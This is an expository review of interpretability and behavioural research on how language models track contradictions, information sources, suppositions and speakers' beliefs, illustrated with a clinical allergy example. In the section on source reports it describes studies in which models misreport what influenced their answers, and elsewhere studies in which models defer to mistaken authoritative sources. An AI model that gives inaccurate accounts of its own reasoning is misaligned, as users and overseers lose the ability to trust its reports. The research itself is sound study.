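A model could register an inconsistency internally even if its answer doesn't show it. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) looked for signs of this in Gemma 3 4B. Lee started with 17 well-known philosophical cases, such as a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle, and the sentence "This sentence is false". To each case he added three rewordings and one coherent statement on the same topic, for example that a square is drawn inside a circle. The model had to label each of the 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined.

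The model gave the expected label 55% of the time and called 58 of the 85 statements paradoxes, including eight of the 17 coherent ones. Lee then trained linear probes on the activation just before the answer to separate coherent statements from the rest. He kept all versions of a case together, so no probe could train on one wording of a case and be tested on another. Balanced accuracy, which gives both groups equal weight and is 0.5 for guessing, rose from 0.50 at the input to 0.79 at layer 18. Classifiers that used only the wording or length of the statements scored between 0.49 and 0.54.

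The probe therefore detected something beyond shared vocabulary, but it is uncertain what. Lee wrote every coherent statement as a control for a famous puzzle, so the probe may partly have detected the difference between the famous puzzles and Lee's controls. The study also included no ordinary falsehoods, such as "Paris is in Canada." The probe would have to separate these from contradictions such as "the object is entirely red and not red" to show that the model represents impossibility as distinct from falsehood. Lee did not change the activations either, so the results don't show that the model uses the signal.

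According to The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude uses one mechanism for the fact that bananas are yellow and another, unconnected one to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. Josh Batson, one of the researchers, told MIT Technology Review that the model is like a book that recommends pizza on one page and pasta on another. It makes no sense to ask which food the book really prefers. On this view, nothing in the model makes its different parts agree.

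The article doesn't describe the experiment, so it is hard to judge how general the finding is or how separate the mechanisms are. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a related Anthropic experiment in more detail. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku three possible years for the end of the Second World War. Features for "correct answer" were active at the option 1945, and certain attention heads used those features to locate the option and retrieve its letter. When the researchers suppressed the features there and added them to a wrong option, the model's answer changed. So the model has a mechanism for marking an option as correct. But the "correct answer" features seemed to depend partly on features that represent 1945 as the end of the war, which suggests that the model's judgement of correctness is not completely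 separate from its representation of the fact.

Two mechanisms that draw on the same fact will usually agree. They can disagree when only one retrieves the fact, or when the conversation affects them differently, as it might if a truth direction flips. Separate mechanisms therefore make contradictions possible, but we can't infer from them how often a model will contradict itself.

### Moore's paradox

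A speaker can also be incoherent without contradicting herself. "It is raining, but I don't believe it is" could be true, since it often rains without somebody knowing, but nobody can sensibly assert it. The philosopher G. E. Moore's explanation was that anyone who asserts something implies that she believes it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether eleven open-weight models and Claude Haiku 5.5 understand this connection.

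The models judged whether a speaker made sense when saying things like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". Overall, they accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than outright contradictions such as "The side gate is closed, but it isn't". People rank the three kinds of sentence in the same order. Rewording the "don't believe" sentences generally didn't make the models accept them more often.

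In another version, Robin reads "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and then adds that she doesn't believe it. This is sensible, because reading a sentence aloud does not commit her to it. Acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points with written reasoning and 40 without it. For ordinary sentences, the change of context added only 6 and 15 points, respectively. The models had evidently not just memorised that sentences of this form are odd.

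Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the judgements came from reasoning about the speaker, Robin. They asked each model what Robin would say in each of twelve situations, and separately which situation she was probably in, given what she had said. In one situation, she has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but believes that it isn't. Most of the models answered that she would call it unsafe and would not say "It is safe, but I don't believe it is". Yet when told that she had said this, they accepted the situation as an explanation. With written reasoning, the model families accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations in which, according to their own answers, Robin would not have said the sentence. Without written reasoning, they accepted between 2% and 34%.

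Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers. This is plausible, but the mismatch could have another cause. A listener who already knows that Robin said something strange has to explain it, and may settle for a situation in which she would rarely have said it. The experiment also concerns only Robin's beliefs, so it doesn't test whether a model would assert something that its own activations represent as false.

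### Why models contradict themselves

One explanation for all these contradictions is that a model has no shared record that it must consult for every answer. As in the box experiments, it may work out each answer only when asked, and two such computations can give conflicting results. This explanation fits contradictory answers to related questions best. It also accounts for the odd combination of results for o4-mini. Within one prompt, the model can check new claims against its own chain of thought, but it no longer has that record in the next conversation.

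The models may still represent the relevant facts. The same fact may be available to both computations, and one of them may fail to use it properly, as when Llama 3 8B represented the positions of all the cities but compared them inconsistently. There is less evidence that models detect contradictory premises and then fail to use that information. Lee's probe separated coherent from incoherent statements better than the model's own labels did (balanced accuracy 0.79 versus 0.67). But the probe was trained on the researcher's labels, while the model was given only a short definition of each category and overused one category.

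The prompts in Islam and colleagues' study favored accepting the premises and answering "True", which partly explains the results. This explains much less of GPT-4o's failure on the maps, because that prompt asked it to report contradictions.

For R's file, an experimenter could distinguish these explanations by asking the model for a treatment plan and then, in a separate run, asking whether the documents conflict. If the model identifies the conflict when asked but ignores it in the plan, and an instruction to report any conflict before planning corrects the plan, the original prompt probably caused the error. If the model doesn't identify the conflict even when asked, the experimenter could train a probe on other patients' files, some with a conflict and some with a negative test for a different drug, so that the probe can't rely on wording alone. If the probe detects a conflict in R's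 file, and strengthening that signal makes the model mention it without also reporting conflicts in consistent files, then the model had the information and did not use it.

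## Keeping track of sources

A doctor who reads R's treatment plan may want to know whether it relies on the letter, on the skin test, or on neither. The model might simply have recalled from training how doctors usually treat a throat infection. Keeping track of sources involves four separate questions:

- which training text a fact came from
- whether an answer came from a supplied document or from parametric knowledge
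- who said something in a conversation
- whether the model's source report, its own statement about where its answer came from, is right.

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it might follow the letter faithfully and then tell the doctor that it relied on general medical knowledge.

### When a document and memory disagree

If a document and the knowledge stored in a model's weights support the same answer, the answer doesn't reveal which of them the model used. Researchers therefore test models with documents that contradict their stored knowledge. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that answers "Paris" with or without a passage that names Paris. If the passage names Rome instead, the two sources support different answers. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 120 questions that it could answer from memory,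 each with a passage that supported a different answer. It followed the passage on 75 questions and its memory on 37, and gave neither answer on the other eight.

Rewording the passage made almost no difference to how often the model's answers followed it. Shuffling its words halved that share, from 64% to 32%, so the model was responding to the passage's content and not just to the presence of extra text. On another set of questions, the same model followed the passage 94% of the time, so how often a model follows a document over its memory evidently varies.

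Whether a model follows a document that contradicts its memory partly depends on how well it knows the fact. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) examines cases where memory is active alongside the document, for instance because the model has already committed to an answer. A Llama model followed the document 85% of the time for the facts it knew least well and 54% for those it knew best. No training text mentions R's allergy, so the model's memory can't contradict the letter about that. But it could override a letter that gives an unusual dose of a common drug.

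The wording of a claim also affects whether a model follows the prompt. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) kept a false claim fixed and varied how much authority the prompt gave it. Qwen 2.5 7B followed the prompt 90% of the time with wording such as "The grass is definitely purple", and 14% of the time when the prompt presented the claim as an unverified rumour.

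Shih and colleagues looked for a direction behind this difference, using prompts in which the claim agreed with the model's memory. Strong steering along the direction changed the model's choices, but it might have pushed activations further than they go in an ordinary run. The researchers therefore swapped the values that naturally occurred along the direction between high-authority prompts (H) and low-authority prompts (L), at eight layers. They measured the result as

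gap closure = [(p(L←H) − p(L)) + (p(H) − p(H←L))] / (p(H) − p(L))

where p is how often the model follows the prompt, and L←H is a low-authority prompt with the value from a high-authority one. Gap closure was 68% in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, and close to zero for random directions. These figures look larger than they are. A direction that carried the whole effect would score 200%, because the swap would reverse the gap. The direction therefore carries about a third of the effect in Qwen and about 15% in OLMo.

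Shih and colleagues tested questions about states and countries. They could read authority almost perfectly on one topic from a direction learned on the other, but changing activations along that direction had little effect on the model's choice. The model seems to represent this information without using it. However, they changed only one layer at a time, and single-layer swaps had also been weaker in the colour experiment.

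Yu and colleagues similarly found that different signals were best for predicting the choice and for changing it. They subtracted the activation after an agreeing passage from the activation after a conflicting one. The size of the difference predicted whether Llama would follow the passage, with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance. The position of the difference along its main axis of variation scored only 0.59. But steering along that axis switched 24 of 110 answers from memory to the passage, while a change of equal size that ignored the axis switched none. Comparing the model's output scores for the two answers predicted the choice even better (0.99), so an observer who only wants to predict it may not need the activations.

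Researchers have also tried to control whether a model gives the document's answer or the one it learned in training by intervening on individual attention heads. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes evidence that the heads promoting each answer can switch roles when the conflict between the answers changes slightly. An intervention on a single head may therefore work on one set of questions and fail on another.

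### Deferring to a source and agreeing with a user

Developers now train models not to agree with everything a user asserts. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested whether this protects models from wrong information in other sources. They gave models trivia questions with a note that attributed a wrong answer to "the verified source". In seven of the eight models, all but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the answers the model had originally got right. In most of the models, the same wrong answer had less effect when it came from a user who claimed to be an expert and "pretty sure". "Pretty sure" is also less assured than "verified", which may explain some of the difference.

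The researchers then found one direction for endorsement by a source and another for endorsement by a user, and removed each in turn. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the model agreed with the wrong answer.

| Model | Direction removed | Wrong answer from a source | Wrong answer from a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
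| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo 3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the user direction did little to stop these models deferring to a source, even though the user and source directions are nearly the same (cosine similarity 0.90 to 0.99, where 1 means identical). The effects were only partly separate in OLMo 3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with users about as much as removing the user direction did.

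In a stricter test, the prompt attributed the same quoted claim to either a verified expert or the user. Shifting the activations from "source" towards "user", without changing the text, removed 55% to 61% of the difference in compliance between the two versions. The models therefore represent who made a claim, and this representation affects whether they accept it.

A clinic can't assume that an assistant that challenges its users will also question a mistaken laboratory report. Removing the response to authority would not be a safe remedy either, because Kumar and Chopra did not test whether the altered models still accepted correct information from a source.

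### Telling supplied words from its own

A model's own earlier statements are another possible source. Suppose it guesses that R may also react to aspirin, and twenty messages later treats this as something the doctor said. Psychologists use the term reality monitoring for the ability to tell what one has perceived from what one has imagined. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested a version of it on six Gemma and Llama models. The model had to either copy the second word of a pair it received or invent a partner for a single word. It then had to identify the second word as supplied or its own.

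When this question came straight after each pair, the models recognised their own words every time. Results for supplied words varied. Llama 3.3 70B identified 94% of them when the whole task was in one message and 100% when it was spread over several, but Gemma 3 12B identified only 48% with several messages. Many mistakes began before the question was asked, when a model wrote a different word instead of copying the supplied one.

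In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about sources. Without feedback, they now identified 76% of the supplied words but only 38% of their own. The gap arose because most models had become biased toward answering "supplied", not because they remembered supplied words better. The measure d′ allows for this bias by comparing how often a model labels its own words as its own with how often it labels supplied words that way. For most models, d′ was about zero, which means they couldn't tell the two apart. Llama 3.3 70B was the clear exception, with a d′ of 2.0 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20.

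Telling the models whether each answer was right raised Llama's score to 2.3 on the shorter list but lowered Gemma 3 12B's to −0.95, which means Gemma had begun to reverse the two labels systematically.

The conversation contained everything the models needed to answer correctly, so their poor performance suggests that they failed to use it. Another possible explanation is that some of the early pairs were no longer available to the models, because Ranjan and colleagues left the context length at the software's default setting, which may have been too short for the longer conversations. The models are also fairly small, and the results may not carry over to the strongest assistants.

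### A trace in the cache

When a user asks a model where its last answer came from, the model could arrive at its reply in several ways. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, distinguished these ways by editing the key-value cache. For every token, each layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The key helps determine how much later tokens attend to that token, and the value is the information they receive from it. The model stores both in the cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Keys and values depend on the preceding text, so the same question can leave different ones in the cache after a relevant document than after an irrelevant one.

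The researchers started with 155 facts, such as capitals, chemical symbols and the authors of books. They used four OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each dialogue had a one-sentence document, a question and the model's answer. The researchers then asked for the source of the answer, which the model had to give as "context" (the document) or "knowledge" (its own). The dialogues about the capital of France looked like this:

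| Document | Answer | Source report |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | Context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | Context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | Knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | Knowledge |

Afendulev and colleagues considered three hypotheses:

1. The model rereads the document when it gets the source question. Changing the document after the answer should then change the report.
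2. The model judges whether its answer fits its parametric knowledge. The same answer should then always lead to the same report.
3. The model reads a trace that it left in the cache while answering. Copying that trace into another run should then carry the report with it.

The analysis included only runs in which the unedited model gave both the expected answer and the expected report. These made up at least 92% of runs in most conditions.

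To test the first hypothesis, the researchers waited until the model had answered, then removed the document from the cache or replaced it with another, leaving the entries for the question and answer unchanged. The reported source never changed in any of the four models. A model that had read about Tokyo and answered "Tokyo" still reported "context" after they replaced the document with the sentence about Canada, although it could quote the new sentence. When a model had answered from memory, inserting a supporting document afterward never changed its report from "knowledge" to "context" either.

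For the transplants, the researchers took two runs with the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the cache entries for the question and answer from one run to the other. Every eligible report then matched the donor run. For example, a model with only the sentence about snow in its prompt reported that "Paris" came from the document. Copying entries between runs of the same kind changed nothing. The visible words and the recipient's document stayed the same, so neither rereading the document nor judging the answer can fully explain the report.

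In three of the four models, copying only the entries for the question changed 75% to 100% of reports, while copying only those for the answer changed at most 3%. Much of the trace therefore seems to form while the model reads the question.

Afendulev and colleagues then looked for the part of the cache that carries the trace. In the two smaller models, they steered the values along the mean difference between runs with a supporting document and runs with an irrelevant one. They computed separate directions for each layer and for the question and the answer, using some kinds of fact, and tested them on other kinds. Steering at three times the mean difference reversed 98.9% to 100% of reports for each kind of document, while random directions of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. Where they checked, the model could still repeat its answer and quote its document, so the steering had not merely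 damaged its memory of the dialogue.

They also fitted directions for the keys and repeated the transplant, but restored the recipient's original position along both sets of directions. This changed only 1.1% of reports in OLMo and none in Qwen. When they transferred only the donor's position along these directions, 97.9% of reports changed in OLMo and 100% in Qwen. The fitted directions therefore account for nearly all of the transplant's effect.

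Steering the values while the model was still answering also affected which source it used. When the prompt told the model to follow the document, steering towards memory switched 71% of OLMo's answers and 51% of Qwen's. With the opposite instruction, steering towards the document switched 85% of OLMo's answers and 73% of Qwen's. The 85% is somewhat weaker evidence, since steering in random directions switched 24% of OLMo's answers in that test.

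With paragraphs adapted from Wikipedia, 97.2% to 100% of reports followed the donor's cache, so the transplant result isn't limited to one-sentence documents. The researchers did not test steering on these paragraphs, and they used only one wording of the source question throughout. They claim to have found a causal trace, but they don't claim that source reports are generally accurate. Their design couldn't have measured accuracy because it excluded runs with an unexpected report.

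They also leave open whether the trace records that a relevant document was available, that the model used it, or both. In the first row of the table, the model reports "context" even though it would have answered "Paris" anyway. A doctor might wrongly conclude from such a report that the plan depends on the letter.

### Whether the report is right

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, judge whether a model correctly reports using a piece of information by running it four more times without that information. When the model originally gave the answer that the information points to, the information counts as influential if at most one of the four new answers matches the original, and as not influential if three or four do. Failing to credit influential information is an omission, and crediting information that made no difference is a false attribution. A model that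 always or never names the source has a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

Eleven frontier models answered questions for which a user had suggested an answer. Nine of them credited the suggestion only 1% to 31% of the time when it had influenced their answer. GPT-5 mini credited it 71% of the time when it had influenced the answer, but also 65% of the time when it had made no difference. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 55% and 23%. No model had a balanced accuracy above 0.66 in distinguishing the two cases.

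Counterfactual training improved smaller models considerably. Zhou and colleagues trained each model on its own responses, leaving the reasoning and answer unchanged but rewriting the final line about sources to agree with the reruns. This training raised Qwen3 8B's balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.86. Omissions fell from 100% to 14%, while false attributions rose from 1% to 14%. Training on shuffled labels left the score at 0.50, so the gain did not come from learning the format alone. When the model was trained to acknowledge influence in its chain of thought, those acknowledgements scored 0.74, but the final line still scored 0.50.

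A simple rule that credits the user whenever the answer agrees with the suggestion scores between 0.76 and 0.89 on this test, because a model rarely gives the suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced it. Answers that agree with the suggestion are a better test, since the rule gives the same result for all of them. On these answers, training raised Qwen3 8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77.

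The skill transferred only partly. Models trained on user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and another AI's answers also improved on some other kinds of information, but hardly at all on notes in the system prompt. Training on user suggestions alone lowered Qwen3 8B's score on tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53, because the model had learned to credit either the user or no source.

Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the trained models introspect. A model might have learned which questions it tends to get wrong without help, and used that to infer when a suggestion had influenced it. Transplanting the cache in a trained model could help show whether its report depends on the trace that Afendulev and colleagues found. A doctor who wants to know whether R's plan depends on the letter would do better to run the model several times without the letter than to rely on its report.

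### Facts that have lost their origin

Even if a model correctly reports that an answer came from its own knowledge, the user doesn't learn which text the fact came from. According to Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, models often can't identify the sources of what they learned. This is unsurprising, because each text makes small adjustments to the same parameters, and later texts adjust them again. Predicting the next token also seldom requires a record of which document contained a fact, and the loss of that record is what concerned Kelly. A common fact may also appear in thousands of documents and so have no single source.

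Yu and colleagues looked in a model's activations for a sign that it had seen a particular text in training. On five small Pythia models, whose training data is public, their measure scored between 0.505 and 0.510, which is about chance. A different measure might still detect such a sign.

Researchers can also try to recover a fact's origin from outside, with influence functions. These estimate how an output would change if the developers had trained the model without a given text. Retraining the model once for every text would be far too expensive, so researchers use an approximation:

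I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the training text, z′ is the output, and L measures how badly the model predicts each. The gradient ∇L lists how L changes with each parameter. H describes the curvature of the average training error, and its inverse adjusts for how easily training can move the parameters in each direction. The score is high if the parameter changes that help the model predict z also help it predict z′.

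The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the error, which it rarely does, and researchers can only approximate H for a large model. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which documents that supported a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. In another study, a keyword search was better than an influence method at finding texts that stated a given fact.

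To test the methods directly, Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with and without the texts that contained a particular fact or grammatical construction, so they could check that a model had learned it from those texts. The texts with high influence scores were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the fact or construction itself. Such scores are not necessarily mistaken. Sindlinger and colleagues mention evidence that models can recall some facts without training texts that mention both entities involved, perhaps by transfer from related facts, and in those cases there may be no document to cite. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) adds that any single attribution method may give an incomplete picture of influence.

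A different approach is to attach sources during training. Khalifa and colleagues gave every document a unique identifier, then trained the model to associate it with the document's contents and later to cite it. This worked on synthetic data without much loss in ordinary text prediction. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of doing this during further training on documents. Passive indexing adds the identifier at the end of each document. Active indexing also restates the facts in varied forms, and trains the model to produce the facts from the identifier and the identifier from the facts. Training both directions makes sense given the reversal curse.

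Methods that have a model cite sources from memory depend on it recalling the right identifier, unlike methods that store sources outside the network. The user can open the cited document and check that it supports the claim, but this wouldn't prove that the model learned the fact there, since it may have learned it from many other documents.

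## Keeping track of assumptions

A doctor who doubts the letter may still ask an assistant what to prescribe if the letter is right. The assistant has to reason as though R were allergic to penicillin, but must not later report the allergy as a fact about her. To do both, it needs some record of which conclusions depend on the assumption.

Natural deduction, a family of systems for writing proofs, keeps such a record. In the version by the logicians Suppes and Lemmon, which *Natural Deduction for the Sheffer Stroke and Peirce's Arrow* (2015) describes, every line lists the assumptions it depends on:

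| Line | Claim | Reason | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone allergic to penicillin should avoid amoxicillin | Premise | 1 |
| 2 | R is allergic to penicillin | Supposition | 2 |
| 3 | R should avoid amoxicillin | Lines 1 and 2 | 1, 2 |
| 4 | If R is allergic to penicillin, she should avoid amoxicillin | Lines 2 and 3 | 1 |

The reasoner supposes P on line 2 and derives Q from it on line 3. Line 4, "if P then Q", no longer depends on line 2, so the reasoner can stop treating P as given. Logicians call this step discharge. Somebody who is sure that R has no allergy can accept line 4 without accepting line 3. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tests models using a proof language in which a supposition counts as given only within its own block of the proof.

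Discharge also allows firm conclusions from uncertain starting points. Erythromycin is an option if R is allergic, because it isn't a penicillin, and it is also an option if she isn't allergic. The doctor can therefore conclude that it is an option without assuming either. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), a scheme for labelling the steps in models' written reasoning, gives assumptions their own label because they matter so much in proofs like this.

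The typical error is to assert line 3 by itself, as if the supposition in line 2 were a fact. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a similar case that a PhD student found while inspecting a model's reasoning about a research question. The model made an uncertain claim, restated it, and later treated it as confirmed without finding new evidence. In later steps, a model may draw only on a restatement that omits "perhaps". This case involved a guess rather than an explicit supposition, and a single case doesn't show how often models make the mistake.

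### Reasoning from false premises

An assumption that contradicts common knowledge makes a good test, because a model that abandons it will give a recognisably different answer. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, used such assumptions to write counterfactual versions of 11 tasks. In one, they changed addition from base ten to base nine, so that 46 + 27 is 74 instead of 73. They also changed Python to number items from one instead of zero, swapped the knights and bishops in chess, and rewrote the premises of logic problems to violate common sense. Both versions of a task require the same reasoning, so a model with a general method should do about equally well on both, provided they are equally hard.

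A model could also fail by ignoring the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added easier questions to check whether the model understood it, such as which number follows another in base nine. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 did better than chance on most of the counterfactual tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the original tasks.

Even so, the models may have kept track of the assumption. The arithmetic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found respond to particular ranges of results in base ten. A model that relies on these neurons could keep track of the instruction to use base nine and still be unable to calculate in it. The logic problems are a better test of whether models keep track of assumptions, because the new premises require no new skill.

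Later tests required no calculation. In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025), a prompt stated that Li Wei lives in Russia and Sergey in China, then asked who lives in Russia. Mistral 7B answered that neither man does, because Li Wei is a Chinese name. On this kind of task, models made more errors in English, French, Swahili and Turkish, the languages in which they had recalled facts well. That fits the earlier finding that a Llama model was less likely to follow a document about facts it had learned well. Similarly, on *GMTW-Ro*, a benchmark of Romanian tasks, models readily answered questions about a passage that agreed with what they had learned but struggled when the passage contradicted it.

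### If, must and might

Ordinary language marks a supposition with words such as "if" and "might". If a model reads that R might be allergic, it should not answer that she is. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge and Struggles with Hypothetical Statements* (2024) tested models on passages that described events as merely possible or as what would happen under unreal conditions, and the models had difficulty.

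In *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024) asked 29 models whether one statement follows from others. They wrote 20 examples of each pattern of inference, and 20 more with invented words, such as "If the flugel was blimmed, then the flugel was zargled", so that the models couldn't rely on general knowledge. On patterns whose validity is undisputed, the best model, Llama 3.1 405B, was right 89.5% of the time without writing out its reasoning. Mistral 7B scored 49.2%, about the same as guessing. Writing out its reasoning raised GPT-4o's score from 79.7% to 88.7%.

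When two things were each possible, almost all the models wrongly accepted the conclusion that both could be true together. A lost phone might be at home, and it might be at work, but it can't be in both places at once. This mistake matters for suppositions because a model that reasoned this way about R could combine possibilities that exclude each other, such as that the letter is right and that the skin test is right.

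The models' judgements also conflicted with each other. Suppose that either Fido is inside or he must be in the garden, and that it is not the case that he must be in the garden. Many models concluded that Fido is inside. This seems wrong, because somebody who has no idea where Fido is could accept both premises. When the second premise was that Fido might not be in the garden, many of the same models rejected the conclusion. If □ means "must", ◇ means "might" and ⊢ means "therefore", their answers were:

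- accepted: p ∨ □q, ¬□q ⊢ p
- accepted: ◇¬q ⊢ ¬□q
- rejected: p ∨ □q, ◇¬q ⊢ p

Anyone who accepts the first two inferences must also accept the last. The GPT-4 models gave this inconsistent set of answers even when they wrote out their reasoning. When Holliday and colleagues put all three questions in one conversation, the leading models were still often inconsistent, and the order of the questions made a large difference.

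The first inference resembles a familiar valid one, "p or q; not q; therefore p". Holliday and colleagues suggest that models overgeneralise from the familiar form, which is what we would expect from pattern completion. But the models mostly rejected another invalid inference, from "If the match is struck, it will light" to "If the match is soaked in water and then struck, it will light". They therefore have some grasp of how a further assumption can defeat a conclusion. A doctor needs the same understanding when a treatment is safe for most patients but not for R.

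These results are from 2024, and Holliday and colleagues compared the models with judgements reported by experts, not with people who took the same test. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) still described this kind of reasoning as underexplored.

### Questions that assume too much

A question can contain an assumption of its own. "When did R's allergy clear up?" presupposes that she had an allergy and that it has gone. Other questions can't be answered because they leave out something essential. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define a missing premise by counting the answers that follow:

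|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P∖{Pᵢ}, Q)| ≠ 1

F(P, Q) is the set of answers to question Q that follow from the premises P. The premises together determine exactly one answer, but without premise Pᵢ they don't.

Fan and colleagues removed one number from each of 582 GSM8K problems. They also paired the questions from 300 easier problems with the wrong stories. In one example, the story is about how many cookies Paco ate, but the question is how many pencils "she" has, which presupposes a person who isn't in the story. They counted a response as recognising the flaw only if it identified what was missing and either declined to answer or asked for more information.

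| Model | Average tokens, complete problem | Average tokens, number removed | Recognised missing number | Recognised mismatched question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% | 99.0% |
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% | 96.3% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% | 99.0% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% | 84.3% |

The last three are reasoning models, and all wrote much more when a number was missing. The extra text helped little, although o1 did slightly better than the ordinary models. When asked only "What is the value of a?", DeepSeek-R1 wrote thousands of tokens and answered "2".

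When a number was missing, 95.5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses included doubt that the problem had a solution, on average at about the second step. Words such as "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" appeared 44.7 times per response, compared with 4.3 times on complete problems, although the responses were less than three times as long.

Fan and colleagues also observed reasoning models proposing assumptions about what the user might have meant. An answer that relies on such an assumption without stating it has the same fault as asserting line 3 of the proof on its own. But the scoring may have penalised some good answers. Suppose a problem asks how far James runs in a week if he runs three sprints on each of three days, but doesn't give the length of a sprint. The answer "If each sprint is 60 metres, he runs 540 metres" discharges the assumption correctly, yet it counts as a failure unless the model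 also asks for the length.

### What a speaker believes

If R writes "I believe that I am allergic to penicillin", an assistant should be able to record that she believes it, even if the skin test is right and she isn't allergic. Models can track what characters in a short story believe, as the experiments on lookbacks showed, but they have more trouble with the beliefs of their users. In *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. Some prompts gave a claim after the words "I believe that" and asked whether the speaker believes it. GPT-4o's accuracy was 98.2% when the claim was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

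The models did much better when someone other than the user held the belief. According to Nature Asia's press release on the study (2025), models released since GPT-4o were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. For a third person's beliefs, as in "Mary believes that", accuracy fell by only 1.6%. These models can evidently separate belief from truth in simple cases. In harder cases, they must work out who had access to which information. *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reran a benchmark of that kind, built from conversations, and found that newer models still did worse than people.

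In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) investigated why models have trouble with the user's own beliefs. They asked ten open-weight models the same kind of question, using 18 ways of expressing a belief. The models were 28 percentage points more accurate on true claims than on false ones with "I believe", and 50 points more accurate with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", they were 14 points more accurate on false claims.

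In a sample of responses, 43% of the chains of thought mainly checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, these responses were right only 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the others. When Nguyen and Salim told the models not to check facts, accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7% for expressions such as "I believe" and "I think". Telling the models to check facts lowered it to 37.2%. They conclude that the models can report a belief but instead answer whether the claim is true.

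That is a reasonable mistake, since few people ask what they themselves believe, and someone who does may want a second opinion. But the improvement is weaker evidence than it looks. The correct answer was always "Yes", so the instruction might only have made the models more willing to agree. Nguyen and Salim controlled for the position of "Yes" among the options, but that doesn't rule out this explanation.

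Their attention experiment has a better control. While Llama 3.1 8B was answering, they reduced its attention to the claim. Accuracy on false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%. When they asked whether the claim was true, and the right answer was "No", accuracy fell only from 83% to 80%. It would have fallen much more if the intervention had just made the model say "Yes" more often. The other nine models showed smaller, mixed or no effects.

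### Possible, fictional and supposed

If a model keeps suppositions separate from facts, its activations may differ between the two. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for a related distinction between probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events. For example, chilling a drink with ice is probable, chilling it with snow is improbable, chilling it with fire is impossible, and chilling it with yesterday is inconceivable. For each pair of categories, they averaged the difference in activations at the final full stop across matched sentences. This average gives a direction in the model's activation space, and they tested whether it could sort sentences from other datasets by category.

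In models with two billion or more parameters, the directions sorted sentences at least as well as the probabilities the model assigned to them. This held even for pairs that contain the same words, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Output probabilities also carry some of this information, since *Shades of Zero* (2025) found that they differ between all four categories.

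However, a direction for impossible events doesn't mark whether something is only supposed. "R is allergic to penicillin" is equally plausible whether the doctor asserts it or supposes it, so an observer couldn't use these directions to detect that the model had started to treat a supposed allergy as real. There is also little evidence that models use them. Lepori and colleagues describe their steering results as preliminary, and changing the kind of event a model writes about wouldn't show that it keeps treating a supposition as a supposition in its later reasoning.

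Lampinen and colleagues suggest that stories moved their truth direction less than conversations did because the pretence was more explicit in the stories. We would expect a smaller shift if the model marked the stories as fiction, but the researchers didn't look for such a mark.

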